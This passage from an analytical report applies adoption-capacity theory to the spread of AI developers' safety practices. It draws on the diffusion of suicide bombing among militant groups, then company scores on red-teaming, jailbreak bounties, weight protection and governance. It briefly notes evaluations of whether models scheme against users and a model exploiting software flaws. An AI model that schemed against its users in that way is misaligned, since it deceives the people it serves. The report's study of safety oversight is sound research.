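Most countries have responded to the carrier by trying to counter it. Submarines and anti-ship missiles cost less than a carrier fleet, and Chavez quotes Horowitz as saying they have become a "vastly more preferred strategy" than attempting carrier warfare. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons allied themselves with the United States instead. This saved them the cost of a weapons program, but their alliance obligations limit their freedom to act. The *Book Review* mentions South Korea, which gave up its nuclear program after the United States promised to protect it.

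These cases make non-adoption hard to interpret. South Korea was capable of working toward a bomb, so incapacity does not explain why it lacks one. A country that buys submarines because it could never afford a carrier fleet is also making a choice, but one shaped largely by its lack of money. North Korea presents the opposite problem, because it built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies. A government that wants something badly enough can spend a much larger share of a small budget on it, and the theory does not explain how large that share will be.

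According to the *Book Review*, Horowitz argues that capacity is necessary to explain how military innovations spread, but not that it is sufficient. *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) starts from incentives instead, arguing that competition among states affects how willing their leaders are to adopt policies that bring in new technology.

Terrorist groups seemed to avoid this problem. Horowitz reasoned that they cannot choose neutrality, because they exist to fight. They seldom fight one another, only governments, so they rarely need to counter another group's innovation. Most are too small to protect an ally, though they can share know-how. He assumed that all of them had a reason to consider any tactic that seemed to work, because they are constantly at risk of being destroyed. If so, differences in adoption would mostly come from differences in capacity.

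### The test on terrorist groups

Suicide bombing also suited statistical analysis, since many groups might have adopted it and a fair number did. Carrier warfare spread to so few countries that Horowitz had to rely on case studies. Suicide bombing also separates the theory's two variables well. The materials for an attack cost about $150 by one often-cited estimate, so even a poor group could afford them. The organizational requirements are much heavier, because a group has to change how it recruits and trains, persuade members to kill themselves, and accept losing them. Al Qaeda had money and committed members, but it still sent people to learn from Hezbollah before bombing two US embassies in East Africa in 1998.

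In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), Horowitz started with 823 groups in a database covering 1968 to July 2006. He kept the 233 that had carried out more than one attack and killed at least one person, which removed groups that may have existed only in name. Of these, 41 had used suicide attacks. He had no systematic data on how much the groups experimented or how they saw their critical task, so he used age, measured in years from a group's formation to 2006, as a proxy for organizational capital as a whole.

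Horowitz then used logistic regression, which estimates how the probability of an outcome changes with other factors. In his simplest model, where *p* is the probability that a group has adopted suicide bombing,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age.

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA) formed in 1969, so its age is 37 and its predicted probability is about 5%. The predicted probability is 17% for Hamas, whose age is 18, and 35% for a group that formed in 2003.

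Age remained significant when Horowitz controlled for motives, region and links to Al Qaeda. When he let the effect of age differ between religious and non-religious groups, only the religious groups showed a clear effect. Their predicted probability of adoption was 50% to 60% in the first five years, 27% by year 15 and 15% by year 22. Among non-religious groups, the probability was never above 7.5% in the first five years, and its decline with age was small enough to be due to chance.

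He argues that a group needs someone to learn from as well as an organization that can change. Religious networks provided the contacts. In 1992 Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them Hamas members, and they apparently trained there with Hezbollah despite the groups' religious differences. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a Tufts University thesis, also found that suicide bombing spread between 1981 and 2000 among groups with social ties. The data cannot show whether another religion's networks would have worked as well, because all the religious adopters were Islamic.

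Horowitz's main example of a group that did not adopt suicide attacks is the PIRA. It modeled itself on a regular army, with brigades and battalions, and judged operations partly by whether its own members would be safe. Fatah, the leading Palestinian group, took up suicide attacks well after Hamas, and only during the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. It did so through a new unit, the Al Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. Fatah had long experience with hijackings and armed assaults, and probably many people who could block a change.

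### Gilli and Gilli's objections

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalyzed the case of suicide bombing in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and concluded that it does not support adoption-capacity theory. Horowitz replied in January 2015, and they answered in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They objected to his evidence on suicide bombing, but they called his book a cornerstone of the field and had themselves found that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare.

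One objection was that Horowitz's age variable really measures when a group formed rather than how long it lasted. Suppose one group formed in 1983 and another in 2005, and each lasted a year. Neither had time to develop a rigid bureaucracy, but their ages in the data are 23 and 1. The simple model gives the 1983 group a 13% chance of having adopted suicide bombing and the 2005 group a 38% chance.

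Eighteen of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing formed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gilli and Gilli argue that some of these groups may have formed because of the attacks and the war that followed, and may have wanted to use suicide bombing from the start. If so, their youth did not cause them to adopt it. About two thirds of the adoptions on Horowitz's own list took place in 2002 or later, which adds to this concern.

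In his reply, Horowitz said that the theory's core prediction compares groups that formed before 1981 with groups that formed after, because only the older ones had settled habits when suicide bombing appeared. He had already predicted a break at about that point in the 2010 article, but his regression did not test for one. It used every year of difference in age, although on this reading the theory gives no reason to distinguish a group formed in 1985 from one formed in 2003.

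Gilli and Gilli added that a comparison of groups before and after 1981 may reflect differences in the groups' exposure to suicide attacks. A group active from 1977 to 1987 had seen very few to imitate, while one active from 1987 to 1997 had seen the campaigns of Hamas and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Horowitz ran new tests that used another measure of age, controlled for a group's last active year and left out groups that had ended before 1987. Gilli and Gilli welcomed these tests as progress on the exposure problem, but pointed out that they do not account for groups that formed after 2001 to carry out suicide attacks.

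Horowitz had anticipated some of this in 2010 by listing how old each adopter was when it first used a suicide attack. Most were young, even in the early years, and these ages avoid the flaw in the founding-year measure. But the list leaves out groups that could have adopted in the same years and did not. Most of the groups around at the time might have been young, so the list cannot show that young groups were more likely to adopt.

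Gilli and Gilli also thought size was a better measure of inflexibility than age, since Christensen wrote about large firms. They found that larger groups were no less likely to adopt, and in some models more likely. Horowitz replied that his theory does not depend on Christensen and that size is the wrong test. He also said that their four size categories were too broad, with one running from 100 to 1,000 members. His criticism of the categories is fair, and Gilli and Gilli accepted it. But in a footnote to his 2010 article, Horowitz had suggested that size might reduce adoption and regretted the lack of data, so it was reasonable for them to collect some.

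### Separating ability from incentive

Gilli and Gilli's most important objection was to Horowitz's assumption that all the groups had a similar interest in suicide bombing. If their interest differed, he was treating 192 groups as unable to adopt it when some may have had no use for it. Gilli and Gilli say his reply did not address this.

They measured incentive by how mechanized the army each group was fighting was, using an index by Todd Sechser and Elizabeth Saunders that counts tanks and other armored vehicles per 100 soldiers. A well-protected army is difficult to hurt with ordinary attacks, so a group facing one has more reason to try suicide bombing. Groups fighting more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt it. In seven of the nine models that included mechanization, a group's age no longer had a significant effect at the 5% level.

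Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets like military bases and police stations, and that Hamas bombed buses, so the number of tanks is irrelevant. Gilli and Gilli answered that 64.5% of suicide attacks were against security targets and another 12.2% against political ones, which are usually well guarded. They also thought it unlikely that a country would protect its patrols and neglect its bases, though they had no data on how well countries protect fixed targets. Horowitz also pointed out that the mechanization data stop in 2001, just before the busiest period. Gilli and Gilli replied that later figures would be misleading because several countries increased their military spending in response to suicide attacks. As a check, they used each country's mechanization in 1981, before the attacks began. Another team using the same index on different data reached similar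 results.

Mechanization is a rough measure of incentive, and Horowitz is right that it misses part of what makes a target hard to attack. But random errors in a measure usually make its effect look smaller, so they are an unlikely explanation for a positive result. The seven models in which age was not significant do not prove that age has no effect. In Horowitz's own model with all the controls and no separate effect for religious groups, the coefficient on age was barely significant, at −0.048 with a standard error of 0.023. A result that marginal can disappear when someone adds a plausible control, so it could not settle the question.

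The case studies have a similar problem. The PIRA's concern for its members' safety could be a habit that kept it from changing, as Horowitz argues, or a good reason for not wanting to send them to their deaths. The PIRA also wanted to limit civilian casualties, and Stathis Kalyvas and Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca think it feared losing public support. Horowitz replies that the Tamil Tigers mostly used suicide attacks against military and other hard targets, so the PIRA could have done the same, but that only shows that the tactic was available. Braun and Genkin (2014) argue in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* that a collectivist culture makes it easier to recruit attackers and reduces the public backlash, so culture may affect both a group's ability to adopt the tactic and its wish to.

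The suicide bombing data therefore do not show that young organizations adopt more easily. Horowitz's finding about networks is better supported, since Gilli and Gilli's criticisms are mostly about age and the Tufts thesis also supports it. The wider theory also has support that does not depend on terrorist groups, the best of which comes from organizations that clearly wanted an innovation, tried to adopt it and failed. The Soviet Union, for example, would not have spent decades on carrier warfare if it had no interest in it. Horowitz cites one possible case among armed groups, the Colombian guerrilla force FARC, which reportedly attempted suicide bombing without success, though some researchers believe it did carry out one attack.

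When a group never tried to adopt an innovation, a researcher needs separate evidence of whether it was able to and whether it had an incentive to. The same is true of AI developers. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, which could mean that it lacks the people to write one or that it sees no benefit in having one. Its age and budget would help a researcher assess the first possibility but could not rule out the second.

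## Which practices demand the most money and organizational change?

Hiring a few experts to attack a model costs a developer some money, and its managers can still ignore what the experts find. Appointing an officer who can stop a release costs little more than a salary, but that person can hold up a product that everyone else in the company wants to sell. According to adoption-capacity theory, such differences in expense and organizational change affect how fast a practice spreads. Nobody appears to have applied the theory to AI safety practices before, so the placements and predictions below are this report's own, and Horowitz might make different ones.

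### Placing the practices

Developers publish few figures on what their safety practices cost, so the ratings for money are based mostly on how many people a practice needs, how long it takes and what equipment it uses. The ratings for organizational change depend on how much a practice alters daily work and, above all, on whether it gives someone the power to delay a product who didn't have it before.

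| Practice | Money | Organizational change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic red-teaming | Low | Low | Staff or contractors can do it, and managers decide what to do about the findings. |
| Bug bounty | Low | Low | The developer pays only for results and can extend a program it already has. |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Medium | Low to medium | It takes specialists, but a bad result binds nobody unless the developer has set a threshold. |
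| Trial of how much a model helps people do harm | High | Low to medium | It needs volunteers, a comparison group and sometimes a laboratory. |
| Outside testing | Low to medium | Medium | Some testers take no fee, but strangers get an unreleased model and need time with it. |
| Protection of model weights | High | Medium to high | It covers the whole company and restricts the developer's own researchers. |
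| Staged deployment | Medium, mostly in lost sales | Medium, or high for developers that publish weights | The developer has to turn customers away and vet the rest. |
| Independent officer who can stop a release | Low | High | One person can overrule the people who run the business. |

Bug bounties have the clearest prices. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and Google pays up to $20,000 for the worst flaws in its flagship AI products. OpenAI's $25,000 prize for GPT-5.5 was open for only two months. These sums are very small for such companies, although someone also has to read and check the reports.

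Dangerous-capability evaluations need more people. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with 19 PhD scientists on just one set of laboratory questions. Computing can be cheap by comparison, since some runs in which Mythos Preview exploited unknown software flaws cost under $50. Evaluations can also become too easy as models improve. Anthropic's newest models solve nearly all of the hacking puzzles it used to rely on, so the company has to look for new measures.

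Uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, are harder to run than tests of the model alone. Panoplia Laboratories ran one in a physical laboratory to see how much models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices in a biological threat scenario. The control group had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, coordinated and partly funded the trial. Companies that share the cost of a single trial presumably find it expensive or awkward to run alone.

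Outside testing can be nearly free. OpenAI lists the nonprofit METR and the American and British government institutes as testers with no financial ties to it. The larger burden is the time testing takes and the control the developer gives up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed testers two to three weeks at most, but even that is a long time for a company racing to release a model.

Protecting model weights affects the whole company. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security, down to the encryption standards. Anthropic's 2025 policy covered its suppliers, offices and workforce as well as its computers. Researchers who are used to working with a model's weights may have to start asking permission. Even a rich developer cannot buy complete protection. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organization RAND that stopping the most capable attackers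 is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic comes closest to having an independent officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release a model and monitors whether the company's safety policy has enough resources. But under the 2025 policy, the officer made the final decision jointly with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them.

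### What the theory predicts

On a strict reading of Horowitz, red-teaming and bug bounties should spread first because they cost little and require little organizational change. Protection of model weights should spread last because it requires a lot of both money and organizational change. Uplift trials and an independent officer should fall in between, since each requires a lot of one but not the other.

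But the leading developers are so rich that money should matter less to them than it did to most navies. Anthropic could commit up to $100 million in usage credits to its Mythos partners, so it can surely afford to hire a risk officer. The main obstacle for such companies should be organizational change. Practices that don't change who has authority should therefore spread first, and those that change who can delay a product should spread last, even when they cost almost nothing.

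This version of the theory also predicts that when one form of a practice leaves managers in control and another doesn't, most developers will choose the first. For example, they would let outsiders test a model but keep the right to edit the results, or appoint a safety committee that can only give advice.

### Results from the companies

The White House commitments offer a first test, since they cover some of the cheapest practices and some of the most expensive. Wang and colleagues gave the 16 companies an average of 35% for red-teaming, 34% for bounties and other rewards for outside reports, and 17% for protecting model weights. Eleven companies got zero for protecting weights. (One chart in the paper gives the software company Palantir full marks instead of a zero, which would raise the average to 23% and reduce the zeros to ten.)

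Weight protection scored lowest, as the theory predicts, but red-teaming scored only 35%, which is low for such a cheap practice. Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at only seven companies and of external red-teaming at eight. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the dangers in the commitment, from biological weapons to self-replication, so thorough red-teaming is evidently not cheap, though a simple version may be.

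Some of the low scores belong to companies like Adobe and Salesforce, whose main business is not training general-purpose models. The eight signatories that have also published a safety framework average about 63% for red-teaming, 56% for outside reporting and 33% for weight protection. The practices rank in the same order, but the cheap ones look much more widespread, which fits the theory better.

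Two smaller items in the same data show the difference between spending money and giving a team authority. Twelve of the 16 companies had done something to advance AI safety research, which can be expensive but gives nobody authority over products. Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, by including the teams' assessments in the steps before a launch and letting the teams act against malicious users. Cost doesn't easily explain that gap, though the wording of both items is vague and a company could empower a team without announcing it.

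Companies also prefer small changes to existing routines. Seven had added AI systems to a bug bounty program they already ran, while four had set up bounties or contests specifically for AI.

The evidence on the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index is more mixed. Five reported testing their flagship models for biological and hacking dangers, and four had outside testers before release. None of the flagships had uplift trials, as expected for the most expensive kind of evaluation. Anthropic ran two on Opus 4.6 but skipped them for Opus 4.7, which was reasonable because the trials are costly and Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview.

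Cost alone does not explain how widely developers adopt these practices. Bug bounties are cheaper than capability evaluations, but fewer developers offer them. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google clearly pay for reports of dangerous model behavior. The institute's summary also credits Meta with bounties for catastrophic risks, but its detailed evidence shows that Meta's program covers only privacy and security flaws. Perhaps developers dislike paying strangers to find embarrassing faults.

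### The gap in governance

A framework that combined the best existing commitments would score 54%, compared with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues call the 54% score the "peer ceiling" and also calculated one for each of the four parts of a framework.

| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, advises and checks) | 75% | 20% | 55 |
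| Treatment (safeguards and security) | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identification (finding the risks) | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation (thresholds and acceptable risk) | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap in governance is large because the ceiling is high, which means that for many governance commitments at least one company has written a good version that most others have not copied. The gap does not confirm that developers resist changes to who decides. If governance as a whole were spreading more slowly than the rest, its median should be lower, but it is the second-highest, and all the medians are within five points of one another.

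The individual governance scores support the theory better. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out a written procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. The median score was 0% both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management committee dedicated to risk. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, where staff independent of a project check how its managers handle risk. All of these commitments cost little compared with training a model, but developers have widely adopted only the written procedure, which doesn't require giving anyone new a say in decisions.

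Developers also tend to choose forms of safety practice that keep managers in control. OpenAI scored 90% for its safety advisory group, whose advice the company's leaders can override. Its board can reverse a decision, but this gives it little more power over managers than a company's board normally has. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside testers report. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the regular outside review covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. This may be changing at Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, has a section on external review of its risk reports, including how the company selects reviewers and what access they get.

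Promises to stop are common, but many are too weak to contradict the theory. Few decisions would disrupt a company more, yet METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve at 25% or less on how clear and binding these promises were. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. Such a promise requires nothing of the company until someone invokes it, and the people who would invoke it are usually the ones who want the product released.

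Firmer promises have also been weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post with an insider's personal views on the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Google DeepMind made a quieter change in 2025, replacing the names of three internal safety councils in its framework with a general reference to an appropriate governance function, so outsiders can no longer tell from the document who is supposed to object.

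### Other explanations for the pattern

Secrecy could explain much of the poor result on model weights, because a company that described its defenses in detail would help attackers. Developers also have a commercial reason to protect weights, since a thief would get an expensive product. It would be surprising if eleven large technology companies did nothing about this. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had publicly met each of their three criteria, so the others could disclose more without obvious harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show that their security is bad.

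METR found promises to protect weights in eleven of twelve frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that weight protection is spreading last. The White House result therefore supports the theory only weakly.

Secrecy does not explain why risk officers are missing from companies' frameworks, since a hacker would learn nothing useful from an executive's name. A company might have a risk officer without mentioning it in its framework, but it would have little reason to hide this from regulators and customers who want reassurance.

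Another possible explanation, from Stelling and colleagues, is that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries but have to invent much of risk analysis. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but nobody has an established way to estimate the probability that a new AI model will cause a disaster. On this view, the ceiling for risk analysis is low because methods are lacking, while the gap in governance exists because developers haven't adopted available methods.

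This explains the ceilings well and supports the theory. If governance practices are inexpensive and ready to copy, developers that lack them must have another reason for not adopting them, plausibly a reluctance to give up control. Alternatively, a risk officer role designed for a bank may not work at an AI developer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practices may not transfer even from one developer to another.

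The two explanations are harder to separate for risk analysis. No company stated the largest probability of severe harm it would accept. Writing down a number costs nothing, but companies may have left it out because nobody knows how to measure a model's risk against it, or because a firm number would limit what managers could approve later.

The peer ceiling may also be too high. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had the best score for a risk committee. A company with less capable models can promise strict oversight more easily, because it is less likely to have to stop a valuable release. Some of the commitments in the ceiling may therefore be easy to make only because nobody has tested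 them.

Differences in business models also make the White House scores harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues criticize the government for asking nearly the same things of every company, including some that largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time. It still had a reason to protect unreleased weights, but much less reason than OpenAI to keep them secret permanently.

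The results support a narrower claim than the original theory. Cost helps explain why uplift trials are rare, but it does not reliably predict the order in which practices spread. A better predictor is whether a practice lets someone delay a product who previously could not. The best evidence for this comes from comparing governance commitments, which differ little in cost.

### Staged deployment and open weights

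Neither the 2026 index nor the White House study has a separate indicator for staged deployment, so their scores cannot show how widely developers use it. The practice also can't be ranked at a single level, because the money and organizational change it requires depend on how a developer releases its models.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it to some users first, watch what they do, and cut off access if something goes wrong. A staged release loses some sales and requires staff to vet customers, but it suits a business that already controls who has an account.

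Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control access to the model. If a serious danger emerges a week later, the developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall the copies people already have. It therefore has to give up control all at once, before it has seen how people use the unrestricted model.

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can still offer the model through its own servers or give the weights to selected partners under strict conditions. It can also publish only its weaker models. Z.ai's two-week hold on GLM-5.3 was a limited attempt at staged release. But a hosted trial mostly produces evidence about a model with its safeguards on, while the main concern after publication is what people can do with the safeguards off.

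Developers can fill part of that gap by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. Meta used such a version in its chemical and biological testing of Muse Spark, according to the Future of Life Institute. But these tests cannot cover everything that thousands of users might try, and they cannot restore the developer's ability to withdraw the model.

A developer whose reputation and customers depend on open weights would have to keep its best models closed for months, or permanently, to stage its releases properly. In Horowitz's terms, that would change its critical task. Two developers with the same budget could therefore need very different amounts of organizational change to adopt the same practice.

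Publishing a model's weights also reduces the value of some other practices. Protecting the weights matters mainly until release, and a jailbreak report after release can improve the next model but not copies already downloaded. Dangerous-capability evaluations become more valuable, however, because the developer has only one chance to decide whether to release the weights. Z.ai and DeepSeek therefore cannot cite open publication as the reason GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 lack such evaluations.

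## Which features of a developer predict adoption?

If open weights don't explain why Z.ai and DeepSeek skip dangerous-capability evaluations, some other feature of these developers must. The candidates include a developer's money, size, age, founding purpose, legal structure, closeness to the technical frontier, and the number and influence of its safety staff. The evidence for most of these is weak because there are only a few developers to compare and the features tend to occur together.

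### Two correlations in the White House study

Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that coordinated the biology trial, kept their promises to the White House better than other companies did. The six members were the six highest scorers and averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that signed early also did better. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%.

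Forum membership and early signing overlap almost completely. All six Forum members signed in July 2023, and the only other company to sign then was Inflection, a chatbot start-up. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the average for the companies that signed in September.

Membership could directly help a company keep its voluntary commitments, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. Members also got a point for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, largely because they belong to the Forum. But one point out of 30 is only 3.3 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap.

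Some other factor is at least as likely to have led the same companies to join, sign early and score well. One possibility is that they were closer to the frontier. The July commitments covered models more powerful than any then released, and the released models they named, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, were all from companies in the first group. The White House evidently started with the companies that had the strongest models, and those companies also had the most reason to test for dangers.

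Government attention may also predict adoption. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a US government institute test their models directly. Contact with officials often gives a company more occasions to document its practices, whether or not it belongs to the Forum.

Early signers also had slightly longer to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because both groups had more than 15 months. They suspect that the commitments already fitted the early signers' businesses better, in which case signing early would predict adoption without causing it.

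Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, seven months before the cutoff for evidence, and each scored 66.7%, while the four founding members averaged 78.3%. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so their data don't show whether Amazon and Meta improved after joining.

### Money, size and the frontier

Wealth does not seem to predict adoption well, even though money pays for specialists and lets a company survive a delayed launch. Apple and Nvidia are among the most valuable companies in the world, but they scored 13% and 50% on the White House commitments. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic and OpenAI scored higher than Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud, which all belong to companies with large profits from other businesses. A very poor developer could not run trials with trained biologists, but hardly any company in either dataset is that poor.

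A developer's size could help or hinder adoption. A large company already has lawyers, security teams and a bug bounty it can extend, but it also has more managers who can object to a change. Scores do not consistently rise or fall with size. OpenAI and Anthropic have far fewer employees than Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta and outscored all four, but smaller start-ups like Cohere and Stability AI did much worse than any of them.

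Closeness to the frontier is a better-supported predictor of adoption. Of the nine companies in the index, only the top four and xAI had published safety frameworks, the same five that SaferAI's researchers counted as being at the frontier. A developer with the strongest models encounters new dangers first. It also can't excuse a release by saying that a rival has already released something more dangerous.

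Z.ai is a useful case because it changed its behavior within two months, once it saw how good GLM-5.3 was at hacking. Its age, size and legal structure can hardly have changed much in that time, but outside attention had changed, since the US government had published its tests of GLM-5.2 in between.

Being at the frontier is a much weaker predictor of how well a developer carries out its practices than of whether it adopts them. xAI has a framework but failed the index overall. All five frontier developers are American or belong to an American company, so American law and officials could account for part of the pattern.

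### Age

Adoption-capacity theory implies that younger developers should adopt more safety practices. Nobody appears to have tested this on AI developers, but the index allows a rough test. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. The table ranks the nine companies by Summer 2026 score and by age, oldest first, and shows the squared difference between each company's two ranks.

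| Developer | Founded | Rank by score | Rank by age | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 2004 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| xAI | 2023 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2023 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) confirms the date for Anthropic, and the others are the founding years in common use. Google DeepMind's date is that of DeepMind, the British company that Google bought in 2014. The three companies from 2023 share the average of ranks 7, 8 and 9. The squared differences add up to 56, so with *n* = 9 companies,

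ρ = 1 − (6 × 56) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 336/720 = 0.53.

A standard correction for ties leaves this at 0.53. Older companies scored higher, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

With only nine companies, however, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would come up by chance about one time in seven. The correlation also depends entirely on the three youngest companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Among the other six, it is −0.54, in the direction the theory predicts.

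Those three companies are an awkward test of the theory anyway. They started in 2023, the year Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework. Horowitz would want to measure an organization's age just before an innovation appears, when these companies were new or did not exist. Their low scores may only mean that they have had less time to hire staff and write policies. Gilli and Gilli raised a similar problem about the terrorist groups, because a group's founding date also determined how long it had been exposed to suicide bombing.

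The correlation also depends on which founding date is used. Using 1998, when Google was founded, instead of DeepMind's founding date raises it to 0.59. But Horowitz restarts a military's age after a change of regime, and the nearest equivalent for a company may be a major reorganization. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, and Meta regrouped its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. With those dates, the correlation falls to 0.27.

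In the White House study, which covers more companies (16), the rank correlation between age and score is about 0.1, again slightly in favor of older companies. It is so small because of companies like Anthropic, the second youngest, which had the second-highest score, and Apple, the third oldest, which had the lowest. Neither dataset supports the claim that age holds developers back, but both are too small and too confounded to refute it.

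### Founding purpose and legal structure

A company's founding purpose affects who applies to work there and what they think their job is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start it, and according to Fortune, it has long presented itself as more responsible than other leading developers. It also ranks first in the index. In Horowitz's terms, a developer should find it easier to delay a model if its staff think their task is to make AI safe than if they think it is to release the best model.

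xAI is a counterexample, at least if a founder's views count as a purpose. Elon Musk supported SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found a gap between Musk's statements and the company's conduct, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

A legal structure can make a purpose harder to abandon. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of them. The trust also has a small part in one safety practice. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The trust, the board, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide that a report leaves out important information.

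OpenAI, which ranks second in the index, is also a public benefit corporation and is overseen by a nonprofit foundation. Google DeepMind, which ranks third, is a unit of an ordinary company. Two cases can't show that an unusual structure helped, especially because founders who care about safety are more likely to choose such a structure. Both companies with unusual structures still weakened their promises to pause.

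### What safety staff know

In a 1990 article, the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal offered a different account of why some companies learn from others. They introduced the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm's people already know. A company that does its own research produces new results and also gets better at understanding other companies' results. A firm that stops investing in a field can fall so far behind that it no longer notices useful new developments there.

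Safety practices are a good test of Cohen and Levinthal's theory because so much about them is public. Any developer can read OpenAI's framework or Anthropic's system cards, but the theory predicts that a developer with few safety researchers will learn little from them. It also predicts that such a developer will adopt the practices closest to what its staff already do, and that developers that hired safety researchers early will keep their lead.

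Z.ai fits the first of these predictions. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, the company described a Safety Center with more than ten technical employees who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers to catch harmful requests. This work counts toward Z.ai's grade for current harms, which was a C-, but contributes little to its grade for risk assessment, which was an F. xAI shows the opposite pattern. It has published a framework but has no evident safety team, and it got an F for current harms. A company with very few specialists can write a framework but apparently can't do much to apply it.

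OpenAI and Anthropic each listed several research teams. OpenAI's include groups that evaluate dangerous capabilities and study whether models scheme against their users. Meta named one team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment and another for security. The number and range of teams roughly follow the index. But a company that wants to adopt safety practices will hire people to do it, so the teams may be a result of that decision as well as a cause.

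Developers often gain outside knowledge through the people they hire. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe their careers before OpenAI dismissed them in the fall of 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and at OpenAI she co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside testers. Cohen and Levinthal emphasized the value of employees who can connect a firm to outside experts, and all three hires had that kind of experience.

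### Culture

In *The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), Dima Adamsky uses national culture to explain why the armed forces of the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel understood the arrival of precision weapons and computerized command differently. Soviet theorists described the coming change in warfare before their country had the technology for it. The United States had much of the technology but did not understand its consequences until years later.

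Lin-Greenberg summarizes Adamsky's distinction between high-context and low-context cultures. People in high-context cultures communicate indirectly, think about problems as a whole and accept large differences in power. Those in low-context cultures are more direct and individualistic and reason from particular cases. High-context cultures should be better at recognizing a revolution in warfare.

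This suggests that, among AI developers, safety teams in high-context organizations would understand early what a dangerous capability means for the whole company, but junior researchers would be less willing to contradict their managers. Teams in low-context organizations would build good tests first and work out later what to do about the results.

The evidence gives little support to either prediction. China usually counts as a high-context culture, but the Chinese developer Z.ai was surprised by its own model's hacking ability. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Alibaba's treatment of whistleblowers did not match its policy, but they found the same at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. National culture also can't explain why Anthropic and xAI, both American, differ so much in their safety practices.

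A developer's culture might explain more. But according to Lin-Greenberg, Horowitz sees the same risk of circular reasoning as with organizational capital, since researchers may call a culture open only because the organization innovated. A fair test would need evidence about each developer's culture from before it adopted any safety practices, and nobody has collected that evidence.

### Whether safety staff can rise

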